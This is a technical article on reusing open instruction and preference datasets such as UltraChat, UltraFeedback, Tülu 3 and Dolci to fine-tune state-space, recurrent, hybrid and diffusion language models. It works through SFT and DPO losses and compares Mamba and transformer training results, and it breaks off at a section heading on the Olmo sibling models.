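# Reusing Open Instruction and Preference Datasets on Non-Transformer Language Models

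## The datasets, the training methods and the architectures

Open instruction and preference datasets are public collections of prompts and responses. Developers use them to train a pretrained language model, which only continues text, to answer requests. UltraChat, UltraFeedback, OpenHermes, Tülu 3 and Dolci are among the best known. Their makers built them for transformers, the architecture behind almost every chatbot of the time, but researchers have since trained state-space, recurrent, hybrid and diffusion language models on them.

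The case for this reuse has three premises:

1. Alignment data, meaning examples that teach a model to behave as its developers and users intend, is text.
2. Any model that assigns probabilities to text can train on it.
3. The behavior that results depends more on the data than on the architecture.

The files contain text. Whether a given model can train on them depends on whether it can compute the values used in the loss functions, the formulas that training minimizes. The claim about behavior is a prediction about experimental results, and it could hold for everyday chat but fail under a deliberate attack.

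### What the datasets contain

An instruction example contains a prompt and one response for the model to imitate. A preference example, usually called a preference pair, contains a prompt and two responses, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected).

UltraChat is an instruction dataset of 1.47 million multi-turn dialogues that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo generated on 30 topics and 20 types of text material. Most later work uses a smaller version. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) first trained on the whole corpus and got a chatbot that capitalized words wrongly and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. They fixed the capitalization in about 5% of the dataset, filtered out the unhelpful replies and kept roughly 200,000 dialogues, now known as UltraChat 200k. This is a small piece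 of evidence for the premise about behavior, because the student model picked up these quirks from the teacher model (the model whose outputs fill a dataset).

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built *UltraFeedback*, which became the standard preference dataset. They took 63,967 prompts from six public collections, including UltraChat, and generated completions for each prompt with four models chosen at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 then read the four completions together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written rationale. Because GPT-4 was also in the pool, it sometimes scored its own completions.

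Preference training usually requires pairs, so most users work with a binarized version of these scores. Tunstall and colleagues took the completion with the highest mean score as the chosen response and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They chose at random, rather than taking the worst of the three, to get more variety and harder comparisons. Binarizing discards the size of the score gap between the two responses. The binarized set is still used, for example in some of the experiments in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026).

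OpenHermes 2.5 is an instruction dataset that the developer known as Teknium compiled in 2023. It pools about a million examples, most of them model-written, from many smaller datasets.

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) at the Allen Institute for AI released a larger and more deliberately chosen mixture of data. The instruction part has 939,344 prompts covering general chat, knowledge, mathematics, coding, safety, other languages and precise instruction following. People wrote a small share of the responses, such as the 9,500 in a set called No Robots. Where a prompt had no response, or only one from a weak model, the team generated a response with GPT-4o. They built the preference part, which has 354,192 pairs, with the UltraFeedback recipe, using a newer pool of 22 models to generate responses and GPT-4o to judge them.

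Tülu 3 differs from the earlier sets in its attention to safety. Tunstall and colleagues trained only for helpfulness, whereas Lambert and colleagues included about 111,000 prompts on safety and non-compliance. These contain harmful requests that the model should refuse and similar but harmless ones that it should answer. When Lambert's team trained an 8-billion-parameter transformer without these examples, its average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores stayed about the same. This is good evidence that data controls how safely a model responds, but the experiment did not vary the architecture, so it cannot show which of the two matters more.

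Dolci succeeds Tülu 3 at the same institute. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published it in several versions in *Olmo 3*. Dolci Instruct, for models that answer without a long reasoning trace, has 2,152,112 prompts for instruction tuning and 259,922 for preference training. For many of its preference pairs, a large model, Qwen3 32B, wrote the chosen response and a tiny one from the same family, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote the rejected response, with no judge involved. For other pairs, the team updated the UltraFeedback pipeline, using GPT-4.1 as the judge and newer models to write the responses. Their first attempts brought no gains. They suspect that most of the responses had become good, leaving too little contrast to learn from. They then always included a weak model among those writing responses and used the worst response as the rejected one.

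One of their experiments shows that the effect of a text depends on how it is used in training. The team took an early reasoning version of Olmo 3 with a benchmark average of 70.3 and trained it to imitate responses from Qwen3 32B, which lowered the average to 64.5. Preference training that paired the same kind of response with weaker ones instead raised the average to 72.9. The team conjectures that the Qwen3 responses were weaker than the examples the model had already trained on, so they were no longer worth imitating, but that the model could still learn from the contrast between them and even weaker responses.

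Language models wrote most of the responses in each of these collections. Every open model in UltraFeedback's pool is a transformer, and so are the Qwen3 models used for Dolci's pairs. A recurrent or diffusion model trained on this data therefore learns to imitate text written by transformers.

Some of the data is also specific to one model. Lambert and colleagues found that preference training works better when the pairs include responses from the model being trained, called on-policy data, and they made 19,444 such pairs with their own instruction-tuned models. The pairs are no longer on-policy when someone uses them to train a different model, even another transformer, so a weaker result on a new architecture is not necessarily due to the architecture.

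### Instruction tuning, preference training and the chat template

Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues the training of a pretrained model on example responses. The loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the response, which has $|y|$ tokens (words or pieces of words). The response's $t$-th token is $y_t$, and the response tokens before it are $y_{<t}$. $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable weights, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. The sum covers only response tokens, so the model uses the prompt as context but is not trained to predict it. This form of SFT requires only a probability for each response token, which any model that generates text from left to right already computes.

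Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, the extra network that older methods train to score responses. Its loss for one pair, in the notation of Lambert and colleagues, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

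The chosen response is $y_c$ and the rejected one is $y_r$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Afzali and colleagues describe the positive constant $\beta$ as controlling how far the model may deviate from the reference, and Tunstall and colleagues set it to 0.1.

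At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so both fractions are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen response from −40 to −36 and lowers that of the rejected one from −38 to −41. The changes are +4 and −3, a difference of 7, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss drops to about 0.40. If the log-probability of the chosen response instead falls by 1 and that of the rejected one by 8, the difference is still 7 and the loss is still about 0.40, even though the model has become less likely to write the chosen response.

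Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs for which training has raised the chosen response's probability, relative to the reference model, more than the rejected one's. A high value shows that the model has learned the comparisons, but it doesn't measure what the model will write in answer to a question.

For each preference pair, DPO needs the log-probability of both whole responses under the model and under its reference, which makes four numbers. A left-to-right model gets each one by summing the token log-probabilities that SFT already uses. Neither the SFT formula nor the DPO formula depends on attention or any other internal part of the model, so mathematically, transformers, recurrent models and hybrids can all train on the data. Diffusion models cannot compute the exact probability of a whole response, so their training has to substitute a computable lower bound, the evidence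 lower bound (ELBO).

The order of the two methods matters. Tunstall and colleagues found that a pretrained model learned nothing from the preferences when it went straight to DPO without SFT. Settings also matter a great deal. Lambert and colleagues trained one early transformer checkpoint, with a benchmark average of 55.7, on UltraFeedback several times. They used a variant of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response, and changed only $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The resulting averages ranged from 46.8 to 57.3. A poor result from a Mamba model trained with a transformer's settings is therefore weak evidence about Mamba, because the settings may be the cause.

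A chat template distinguishes questions from answers, which the losses also leave unspecified. It is a fixed format that turns a dialogue into one string of text, with one marker to open the user's turn, another to open the assistant's turn, and a third to end the response. During training, the software inserts these markers into every example. In use, it puts the user's message in the same format and adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model then generates text until it produces the end marker. The model processes the template as plain text, so the template works with any architecture. The choice of template still affects results. Lambert and colleagues compared five templates on one transformer with one instruction mixture, and the averages ranged from 51.6 to 53.0.

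### How the four kinds of model read and write text

A transformer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. Its attention layers compare the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and add up the corresponding values, giving most weight to the best matches. The model uses the result to predict the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Every earlier token stays available as a separate entry, which makes exact lookup easy but requires memory that grows with the text. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that one ordinary attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model stores 512 MiB for a text of about 32,000 tokens.

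A state-space model (SSM), such as Mamba, keeps no such list. It carries the past in a state of fixed size and updates it at each token:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector for the current token, $h_{t-1}$ is the state before it and $h_t$ is the state after it. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept, and $B_t$ sets what the new token adds. The model predicts the next token from $h_t$. In Mamba both $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the current token, so the model can learn to keep information from some tokens and ignore others. If the state is a single number and $A_t$ stays at 0.9, an instruction keeps about half a percent of its original weight after fifty tokens, compared with all of it if $A_t$ stays at 1.

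Recurrent models in general, such as RWKV, work in the same way with different update rules. Gated DeltaNet, which many current models use, stores a matrix $S_t$. Merrill and colleagues give the update, in the version they adopt, as

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\alpha_t\,(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + v_t k_t^\top$$

where $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the token's key and value and $I$ is the identity matrix. The gate $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, fades the whole memory. The bracket changes whatever the memory holds under the key $k_t$, and the last term writes the new value there. (The gate $\beta_t$ has nothing to do with the $\beta$ of DPO.) The factor 2 is an addition to the original design, and it allows a stored value to change sign, which helps with tracking something that keeps changing as the text goes on. A layer of this kind takes up 1.05 MiB however long the text becomes.

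According to Merrill and colleagues, recurrent models struggle to copy and recall text because a bounded state cannot hold everything, while transformers cannot reliably track a changing state over many steps. Both weaknesses bear on the premise about behavior. An example that teaches a model to quote a contract word for word is the same text for both architectures, but a transformer can look back at the whole contract when it starts to write, while a recurrent model has only what its state has retained.

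Hybrid models consist mostly of recurrent layers, with a few attention layers for exact lookup. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, Moonshot's Kimi Linear, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4 as hybrids. Granite and Nemotron use Mamba layers, while Qwen and Kimi use layers from the newer DeltaNet family. Raschka, in *hybrid attention*, finds the ratio of recurrent to attention layers more informative than the label "hybrid". That ratio ranges from about 3:1 in Qwen 3.5 to 7:1 in Ling 2.5.

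More hybrids followed in 2026. Kimi (2026) announced K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model built on Kimi Delta Attention, a refinement of Gated DeltaNet. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, K3's weights came out in July and K3.1 Pro's in November, and both models have 69 recurrent layers. The table uses these counts and Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
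|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 |
| Kimi Linear | 20 Kimi Delta Attention | 7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 Mamba-2 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (August 2026) | 34 Kimi Delta Attention | 11 |
| Ling 3.0 line, 560B (October 2026) | 63 Kimi Delta Attention | 9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 |
| Olala v1.0 Mini (November 2026) | 29 Mamba-3 | 7 |

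The field has not settled on hybrids, though. GLM-5.4 and Tencent's Hy4, both from late November 2026, use attention throughout. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* reports that one developer returned to regular attention because linear attention, which is recurrent, seemed fine on ordinary prompts but had poor accuracy in reasoning and multi-turn tasks. This is a developer's account of its own product, not a controlled test, but it is a reason to check whether two architectures that behave alike on easy inputs differ on hard ones.

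A diffusion language model differs from all of these in the order in which it generates tokens. It starts with the prompt followed by a row of masked positions. At each step, the network processes the whole row, using context on both sides of each mask, and predicts a token for every masked position. The software keeps some of the predictions, typically the most confident, and masks the rest again, repeating until no masks remain. The network is usually a transformer that can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so the procedure is more novel than the layers. Such a model may fix the end of a response before its beginning, which is impossible for the left-to-right models whose outputs make up the datasets.

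### Three senses of transfer

To say that alignment data "transfers" to a new architecture can mean three things, each more demanding than the last.

*Usability* means that the model can train on the data. A recurrent model passes this test if training on UltraChat 200k lowers its loss on held-out dialogues and it then answers a user's question instead of adding more questions. Hybrids routinely pass this test. For example, in November 2026 Nous Research released a supervised fine-tune of Qwen3.8-27B, which has 48 DeltaNet layers and 16 attention layers.

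*Behavioral match* means that the data produces the same measured behavior in ordinary use. For example, a transformer and a Mamba model both trained on Tülu 3 match if they refuse about the same share of plainly harmful requests and answer about the same share of harmless ones.

Lambert and colleagues repeated their SFT runs, changing only the random seed. The benchmark average ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 for their 8-billion-parameter model and from 70.0 to 72.6 for their 70-billion-parameter model, so a two-point gap between architectures may be noise. A larger gap may come from pretraining. After training on the same instruction mixture, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on a mathematics benchmark and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4, although both are transformers. A fair comparison of architectures therefore requires models pretrained on nearly the same text.

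*Robustness match* means that the behavior holds equally well in situations the data did not cover. For example, the same two models might receive a 50,000-token document with a safety instruction at the top and a harmful request at the bottom. Lambert and colleagues cut their SFT examples off at 4,096 tokens, so that training included nothing similar for either model. The transformer can still attend directly to the instruction if its context window is long enough. The Mamba model has to retain the instruction through some 50,000 updates of a fixed-size state, so two models with identical refusal rates on short prompts could easily differ here.

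## Training state-space and recurrent models on the same examples and preferences

Training software treats a language model as a function from tokens to scores. It passes in a row of token numbers and gets back, for every position, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Mamba and RWKV return the same table of scores as a transformer does, so the code that computes the SFT loss runs on them unchanged. One training step goes as follows:

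1. The software puts a dialogue into the chat template and converts the text to token numbers.
2. The model reads the numbers and returns its scores for the next token at every position.
3. The software shifts the text by one place, so that it compares the scores at position 10 with the token at position 11.
4. It skips the positions that belong to the prompt and computes the loss on the response.
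5. It calculates how each weight affects the loss and changes the weights slightly to lower it.

Architecture matters only in step 2, where the model processes the text, and in step 5, which traces the error backward through the same layers. Standard libraries can run step 5 for any layer with defined derivatives.

For DPO, the software runs the first three steps on both responses in a pair, once with the model being trained and once with the frozen reference model. This produces the four log-probabilities in the DPO formula.

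### What developers had to adapt

The chat template needed a small change for RWKV. Developers of transformers usually add the template's markers to the tokenizer's vocabulary so that each becomes a single token, but the standard RWKV tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary without them. EleutherAI's *Hermes-RWKV-v5-7B-HF*, a recurrent model with 7.5 billion parameters, was trained on the unchanged dialogues of OpenHermes 2.5 in the usual chat format, except that two unused character codes, ASCII 22 and 23, replaced the markers for the start and end of a turn.

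A mismatch between the prompt's template and the one used in training can look like a flaw in the model. If someone sends Hermes-RWKV the usual markers, the tokenizer splits them into ordinary tokens that did not serve as markers in training, and the model may answer badly or fail to stop. A fair comparison of architectures uses the template each model was trained on.

The training code around the loss may also need changes. Justus Mattern and Konstantin Hohr had to modify the Trainer class in Hugging Face's widely used libraries to tune Mamba in 2023, and RWKV users wrote a separate trainer for DPO. Padding needs care too, because the software fills out the shorter examples in a batch with dummy tokens. A transformer can mask these out, but a recurrent layer updates its state with every token it processes, so the dummy tokens must come after the real text unless the code skips them.

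Many developers lack the computing resources to update every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model and trains small matrices attached to some of its layers. In transformers, these are often attached to the layers that produce queries, keys and values, which Mamba doesn't have. In *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024) attached the matrices to the layer that controls what each token erases from the state and writes to it. In Mamba-2, adapting only this layer beat adapting only the block's other linear layer in 29 of the 35 comparisons in their table (they report 32 in the text), mostly by less than a point.

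Numerical precision was a bigger worry. Developers normally fine-tune with 16-bit numbers to save memory, which means rounding every value. In a recurrent model a rounding error enters the state and passes through every later update, and Mamba's own developers advised caution for this reason. Halloran and colleagues proved that the error cannot grow exponentially. Mamba's design keeps every entry of $A_t$, the factor that multiplies the old state at each token, between 0 and 1, so an error of size $\varepsilon$ in the state becomes, $n$ tokens later,

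$$A_{t+n} \cdots A_{t+2}\,A_{t+1}\,\varepsilon \le \varepsilon$$

They also tested this by fine-tuning small models on Alpaca, an older instruction dataset, and comparing accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, between 16-bit training with LoRA and full 32-bit training. With the BF16 number format, accuracy differed by an average of 0.18 points for Mamba and 0.28 for Pythia, a family of transformers. Models this small score close to chance on MMLU, so the experiment is not very sensitive, but they found no sign that recurrence makes 16-bit tuning unsafe.

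### Early chat models

In 2023 the developer of RWKV fine-tuned the Raven chat models on Alpaca, ShareGPT and other public instruction data. Later that year, Mattern and Hohr (2023) trained Mamba-2.8B on 16,000 dialogues from UltraChat 200k to create *Mamba-Chat*, which they presented as the first chat model with a state-space architecture. Training with their published settings fits on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

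In a fuller run, *mamba-2.8b-ultrachat*, the developer xiuyul trained another 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba for one pass through UltraChat 200k. The loss on held-out dialogues fell from 1.91 after the first update to 1.19 after 250 updates. These losses correspond to the uncertainty of an even choice among about 6.7 tokens at each position at the start and 3.3 at the end. Phi-2, a transformer of nearly the same size, reached a loss of 1.193 on the same dataset, according to Featherless' *phi-2-sft-ultrachat-full*. The two values are close, but losses per token are not directly comparable here because the models use different tokenizers. A tokenizer that cuts text into shorter pieces makes each piece easier to predict.

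In a sample EleutherAI published from Hermes-RWKV, a user asks for a poem about mathematics in the style of Emily Dickinson. The model writes a rhyming poem followed by the end-of-turn token, so it learned from OpenHermes both to answer and to stop. There is less evidence for preference training on RWKV. The developer of *RWKV-5.2-3b-World-DPO* used LoRA on 1,000 randomly chosen UltraFeedback pairs and reported no results.

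All of this supports usability. For anything about behavior, someone has to measure the tuned model against a transformer.

### In-context learning after tuning on OpenHermes

Halloran and colleagues made such a comparison for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without changing the weights. This is a natural test for a recurrent model, because it has to carry the examples in its state.

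One study tuned Mamba, Mamba-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on OpenHermes for one pass, using LoRA and nearly identical settings. All three families had been pretrained on the same corpus for about the same number of tokens, which a fair comparison requires. The paper's text gives 242,000 examples, but its appendix links to the much larger OpenHermes 2.5, so it is uncertain which version of the dataset was used.

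The tests were five multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense and school science. Halloran and colleagues recorded accuracy with no examples in the prompt and with one, three and five, and averaged the percentage improvement over no examples. If $a_k$ is the accuracy with $k$ examples, the gain on one benchmark is

$$G = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k \in \{1,3,5\}} 100 \times \frac{a_k - a_0}{a_0}$$

Each headline figure is Mamba's relative gain divided by that of comparable Pythia models. Suppose examples raise a Pythia model from 50% to 52%, a relative gain of 4%, and a Mamba model from 60% to 61.2%, a relative gain of 2%. Mamba's ratio is then 50%, although it answers more questions correctly both with and without the examples.

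Before instruction tuning, Mamba's gain was 38% of Pythia's and Mamba-2's was 82%. After all three families were tuned on OpenHermes, Mamba's gain was 81.5% of Pythia's and Mamba-2's was 133%. Every Mamba model except the smallest now improved steadily as the number of examples grew, including the largest, which had not done so before tuning. Tuning on conversations therefore changed how well these models use their prompts, not just their style.

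The ratios of Mamba's gain to Pythia's are harder to interpret because the models start from different scores. In the zero-shot results from *Mamba* (2023), the pretrained Mamba-2.8B averages 62.2 on the same five benchmarks, and Pythia-2.8B averages 58.0. Mamba's gain may be small partly because it scores higher without examples. A ratio can also rise because Pythia's gain shrank. The gap can also disappear on other tasks. *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (2024) found that pretrained Mamba closely matches transformers at fitting simple functions and on a set of language tasks.

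The benefit appeared in Mamba and Mamba-2 models with at least 370 million parameters but not in those with 130 million. Tuned transformers with 160 million parameters or fewer also gained little or nothing from examples, so the threshold doesn't look specific to state-space models. Halloran and colleagues also used a learning rate five times higher at 370 million parameters than at 130 million, which may explain part of the difference.

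The difference between Mamba and Mamba-2 is harder to dismiss. Both were trained on the same examples and the same pretraining corpus, yet Mamba scored well below Pythia and Mamba-2 scored well above it. Halloran and colleagues point out that Mamba-2's state is four times larger. That fits the idea that a bigger state holds more of the prompt, though Mamba-2 differs from Mamba in other ways too. The difference is evidence against a strong form of the premise that behavior depends mostly on the data, at least for this one ability. The benchmarks do not cover refusals or instruction following.

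### A worked example of DPO on Mamba

After the UltraChat stage, xiuyul trained the same model on the binarized UltraFeedback pairs to make *mamba-2.8b-zephyr*. The learning rate and the three passes through the data match those of Zephyr-7B-β, the transformer that Tunstall and colleagues had trained on the two datasets. On held-out pairs, Mamba reached a preference accuracy of 0.786, a mean margin between chosen and rejected responses of 1.16, and a loss of 0.50. The model card for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta* lists 0.781, 3.80 and 0.75. Zephyr's loss is higher even though its mean margin is more than three times as large.

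To see how this can happen, start with what the software logs. It gives each response $y$ a reward, which is $\beta$ times the change in the response's log-probability since the start of preference training:

$$r(y) = \beta\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Ai2's *RewardBench*, a benchmark for reward models, uses the same comparison with the reference model to test DPO models as judges of responses. The margin of a pair is $m = r(y_c) - r(y_r)$. The pair counts as correct if $m$ is above zero, and its loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$, which equals $\log(1 + e^{-m})$.

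Suppose a model has margins of 2, 2, 2 and −1 on four held-out pairs. It gets three of the four right, so its accuracy is 0.75, and its mean margin is 1.25. The loss is 0.13 on each correct pair and 1.31 on the wrong one, for an average of 0.42. If every margin triples, to 6, 6, 6 and −3, accuracy stays at 0.75 and the mean margin rises to 3.75. The loss on each correct pair falls almost to zero, but the loss on the wrong pair rises to 3.05, which raises the average to 0.76.

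The loss on a pair the model ranks correctly cannot fall below zero, however large the margin, whereas the loss on a pair it ranks wrongly keeps growing almost in proportion to the error. A model that becomes more confident about every pair will therefore increase its loss on the wrong ones by much more than it reduces its loss on the right ones. If all of Zephyr's held-out pairs had its mean margin of 3.80, its loss would be only 0.02. Its actual loss of 0.75 must come from a minority of pairs on which it is confidently wrong.

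In Zephyr's training log, held-out loss was lowest, at 0.496, after 400 updates, about a fifth of the way through the first pass. At that point its accuracy was 0.797 and its mean margin was 1.51, close to Mamba's final values. By the end of the third pass, Zephyr, the transformer, had nearly memorized its training pairs, with a loss of 0.005 on them, while Mamba's was still 0.34.

Architecture is only one possible reason. Zephyr also has 2.5 times as many parameters and a different pretraining corpus, and it took twice as many updates because its batches were half the size.

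The higher loss also does not mean that Zephyr is the worse assistant. Tunstall and colleagues found that this overfitting did not harm its score on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. A Zephyr co-author argued in Interconnects' *RLHF progress* that calling this overfitting was premature, because further DPO on UltraFeedback keeps raising scores on chat benchmarks such as AlpacaEval.

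Margins are even harder to compare across runs than losses, because the logged reward is multiplied by $\beta$. Dividing a change in the logged reward by the matching change in log-probability recovers $\beta$, which is 0.1 for both Mamba and Zephyr. *zephyr-7b-dpo-full-beta-0.2* was trained from Zephyr's instruction-tuned model with a $\beta$ of 0.2, and Alignment Handbook's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, a LoRA version of the same recipe, has a $\beta$ of 0.01.

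A transformer of Mamba's size would make a better comparison than a 7-billion-parameter one, but the available candidates all differ from the Mamba run. *llama-3.2-3b-dpo-2* is the closest match among those with full logs. Its developer used the same learning rate, number of passes and $\beta$, but added preference pairs from a second dataset, Orca, and doubled the batch size. The table shows the rewards of all five runs converted back into average changes in log-probability.

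| Run | β | Accuracy | Mean margin | Loss | Change, chosen | Change, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *mamba-2.8b-zephyr* | 0.1 | 0.786 | 1.16 | 0.50 | −4.5 | −16.1 |
| Zephyr-7B-β (Hugging Face) | 0.1 | 0.781 | 3.80 | 0.75 | −45.2 | −83.2 |
| *zephyr-7b-dpo-full-beta-0.2* | 0.2 | 0.766 | 4.11 | 0.79 | −16.1 | −36.7 |
| QLoRA run (Alignment Handbook) | 0.01 | 0.742 | 0.66 | 0.55 | −86.1 | −152.5 |
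| *llama-3.2-3b-dpo-2* | 0.1 | 0.785 | 5.92 | 0.58 | +17.4 | −41.7 |

The QLoRA run moved the probabilities furthest apart, by about 66 units compared with 12 for Mamba. Ranking the five models by margin would still put it last, but only because of its $\beta$.

The last two columns also show that DPO can affect models differently even when their preference accuracy is nearly equal. Mamba, Zephyr and the Llama model have accuracies within half a percentage point of each other, but DPO made Llama more likely to write the chosen responses, Mamba somewhat less likely, and Zephyr much less likely. When the probability of both responses falls, other texts become more likely, and preference accuracy doesn't measure which ones.

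A model can also score well on accuracy while still giving the rejected response a higher probability, because accuracy is measured relative to the reference model. After training, Mamba's average log-probability is −359 for the chosen responses and −290 for the rejected ones, perhaps because the chosen responses are longer. *qwen3 4b dpo ultrafeedback lora* reports the same effect in a small transformer. Its checkpoint was right 49.8% of the time, about chance, when scored by which response had the higher probability, and 66.6% of the time when scored relative to the reference.

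All the accuracies in Mamba's log are multiples of 1/252 and all those in Zephyr's are multiples of 1/64, so the software apparently counted only 252 pairs for Mamba and 64 for Zephyr. The standard errors are therefore about 2.6 and 5.2 percentage points, and a true difference of ten points in either direction would be compatible with these results. Even if the two models had equal accuracy on the same pairs, they could make different errors and disagree on as many as 43% of the pairs.

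Two more transformers are close to Mamba in size. *phi-2-dpo-renew1* was built from the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 with the same two datasets and reached an accuracy of only 0.631, with a margin of 0.45 and a loss of 0.58. Its instruction tuning used LoRA, so the result reflects the training recipe more than the transformer architecture. Stability AI's *Stable Zephyr 3B* used UltraChat, UltraFeedback and several other datasets. DPO raised its MT-Bench score from 6.04 to 6.64, but Stability AI gives no preference accuracy, and Mamba has preference figures but no MT-Bench score.

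A hybrid distilled from a transformer also reached almost the same accuracy after DPO on UltraFeedback, 0.789 (JunxiongWang, *mamba_0_5_dpo_ep3*). So models with quite different layers learn to rank these pairs about equally well, which makes a gross failure of preference training on recurrent models unlikely. Determining whether the models would also write similar answers would require comparing their answers to the same prompts.

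### Long prompts and a state of fixed size

A system prompt is the text a developer places before a conversation to set rules for the assistant, such as answering in French or never giving medical doses. A recurrent model has to keep these rules in its state for the whole conversation.

The model can lose the rule in two ways. The rule can fade, because multiplying the state by $A_t$ at every token shrinks it along with the rounding errors. Later text can also interfere with the rule, when the model stores something new in an overlapping part of the state. Fading depends on how many tokens have passed since the rule appeared, while interference depends on how much else the model has to store.

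Short training examples may hide the fading. Suppose one entry of the state holds a rule, and its $A_t$ averages 0.9998 after training. Over 4,096 tokens, the length at which Lambert and colleagues truncated their Tülu 3 examples, the entry keeps 44% of its original value, which may well be enough. Over 50,000 tokens it keeps less than 0.005%. To keep half of its value over 50,000 tokens, $A_t$ would have to average 0.999986. Both averages can work on every example in the dataset, so training on them does little to favor the higher one. In principle Mamba could keep $A_t$ close enough to 1 to hold a rule indefinitely, but training may not teach it to.

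The best recent measurements are of models without instruction tuning. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained a transformer and four recurrent models of the DeltaNet and gated linear attention families, each with about 340 million parameters, on the same 15 billion tokens. On most held-out text the recurrent models did as well as the transformer, with losses between 0.02 lower and 0.04 higher. But when a rare word reappeared after the same preceding word, at least 512 tokens after its first appearance, their losses were 0.52 to 0.85 higher, so they gave the correct token roughly half the probability that the transformer did.

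Ordinary questions barely exposed this weakness. In one test, Lindqvist and Orvieto changed the answer inside a document and checked whether the models followed the edited text. When asked an ordinary trivia question, the transformer gave the new answer 16.4% of the time and the strongest recurrent model, Kimi Delta Attention, did so 14.4% of the time. When the prompt instead ended with the four words immediately before the answer in the document, the figures were 73.8% and 60.3%. A chat benchmark built from ordinary questions could therefore rate two assistants as equal even though one is clearly worse at retrieving exact text from its prompt.

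Lindqvist and Orvieto found plenty of unused room in the state, which suggests that its size is not the problem. When they trained single layers to memorize random pairs of tokens, the number of pairs a layer could recall grew in proportion to its state size, at about one pair for every 32 to 36 numbers in the state. At that rate, a layer as large as those in their language models should recall about 3,600 pairs. They tested this prediction with 4,096 pairs in a context of 16,000 tokens, and a DeltaNet layer recalled 3,442. A system prompt with forty rules is tiny by comparison, though a rule in natural language is not the same as a pair of tokens.

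Pretraining gave recurrent models too little practice at long-range recall, because only 1.7% of the tokens in the researchers' sample of web text repeated a rare word pair from earlier in the same context. The transformer learned to copy from its context anyway, but a representative recurrent model did not do so reliably until the researchers fine-tuned it on copying. They also changed the last fifth of pretraining by repeating sentences within the context and giving more weight to tokens that a longer context helps to predict. These two changes closed the long-distance gap with the normally trained transformer but made general language modeling slightly worse.

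A transformer can already copy from its context before instruction tuning, so UltraChat or Tülu 3 only has to teach it when to do so. A recurrent model may need to learn the skill itself from the same dataset, and collections of mostly short exchanges are poorly suited to teaching it. If so, the remedy would be to add examples whose right answer depends on a rule or detail thousands of tokens back. Nobody seems to have tested this on an instruction-tuned recurrent model yet, and comparable measurements of how well such models retain a system prompt are also missing.

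Any such test would need a transformer for comparison, because transformers also get worse in long conversations. In *Rhea* (2025), Mistral-7B scored 8.54 on the two-turn MT-Bench and 6.32 on a version with much longer conversations. The two versions use different questions, so length may not explain the whole drop. When the researchers showed the model only the most recent turns, its score on the long version fell further, to 5.03. The early turns evidently contained information the model still needed, which a recurrent model would have to keep in its state.

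## Sibling models trained on the same data

The Mamba and Zephyr runs differed in size, pretraining text and batch size as well as architecture, and any of these could explain the gaps between them. Sibling models avoid most of this problem because they come from one developer and have nearly the same size and training data, but different architectures. The closest such pair with Dolci post-training is Olmo 3 7B, a transformer, and Olmo Hybrid 7B, both from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) accompanied the hybrid's release in March.

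### How alike the two Olmo models are

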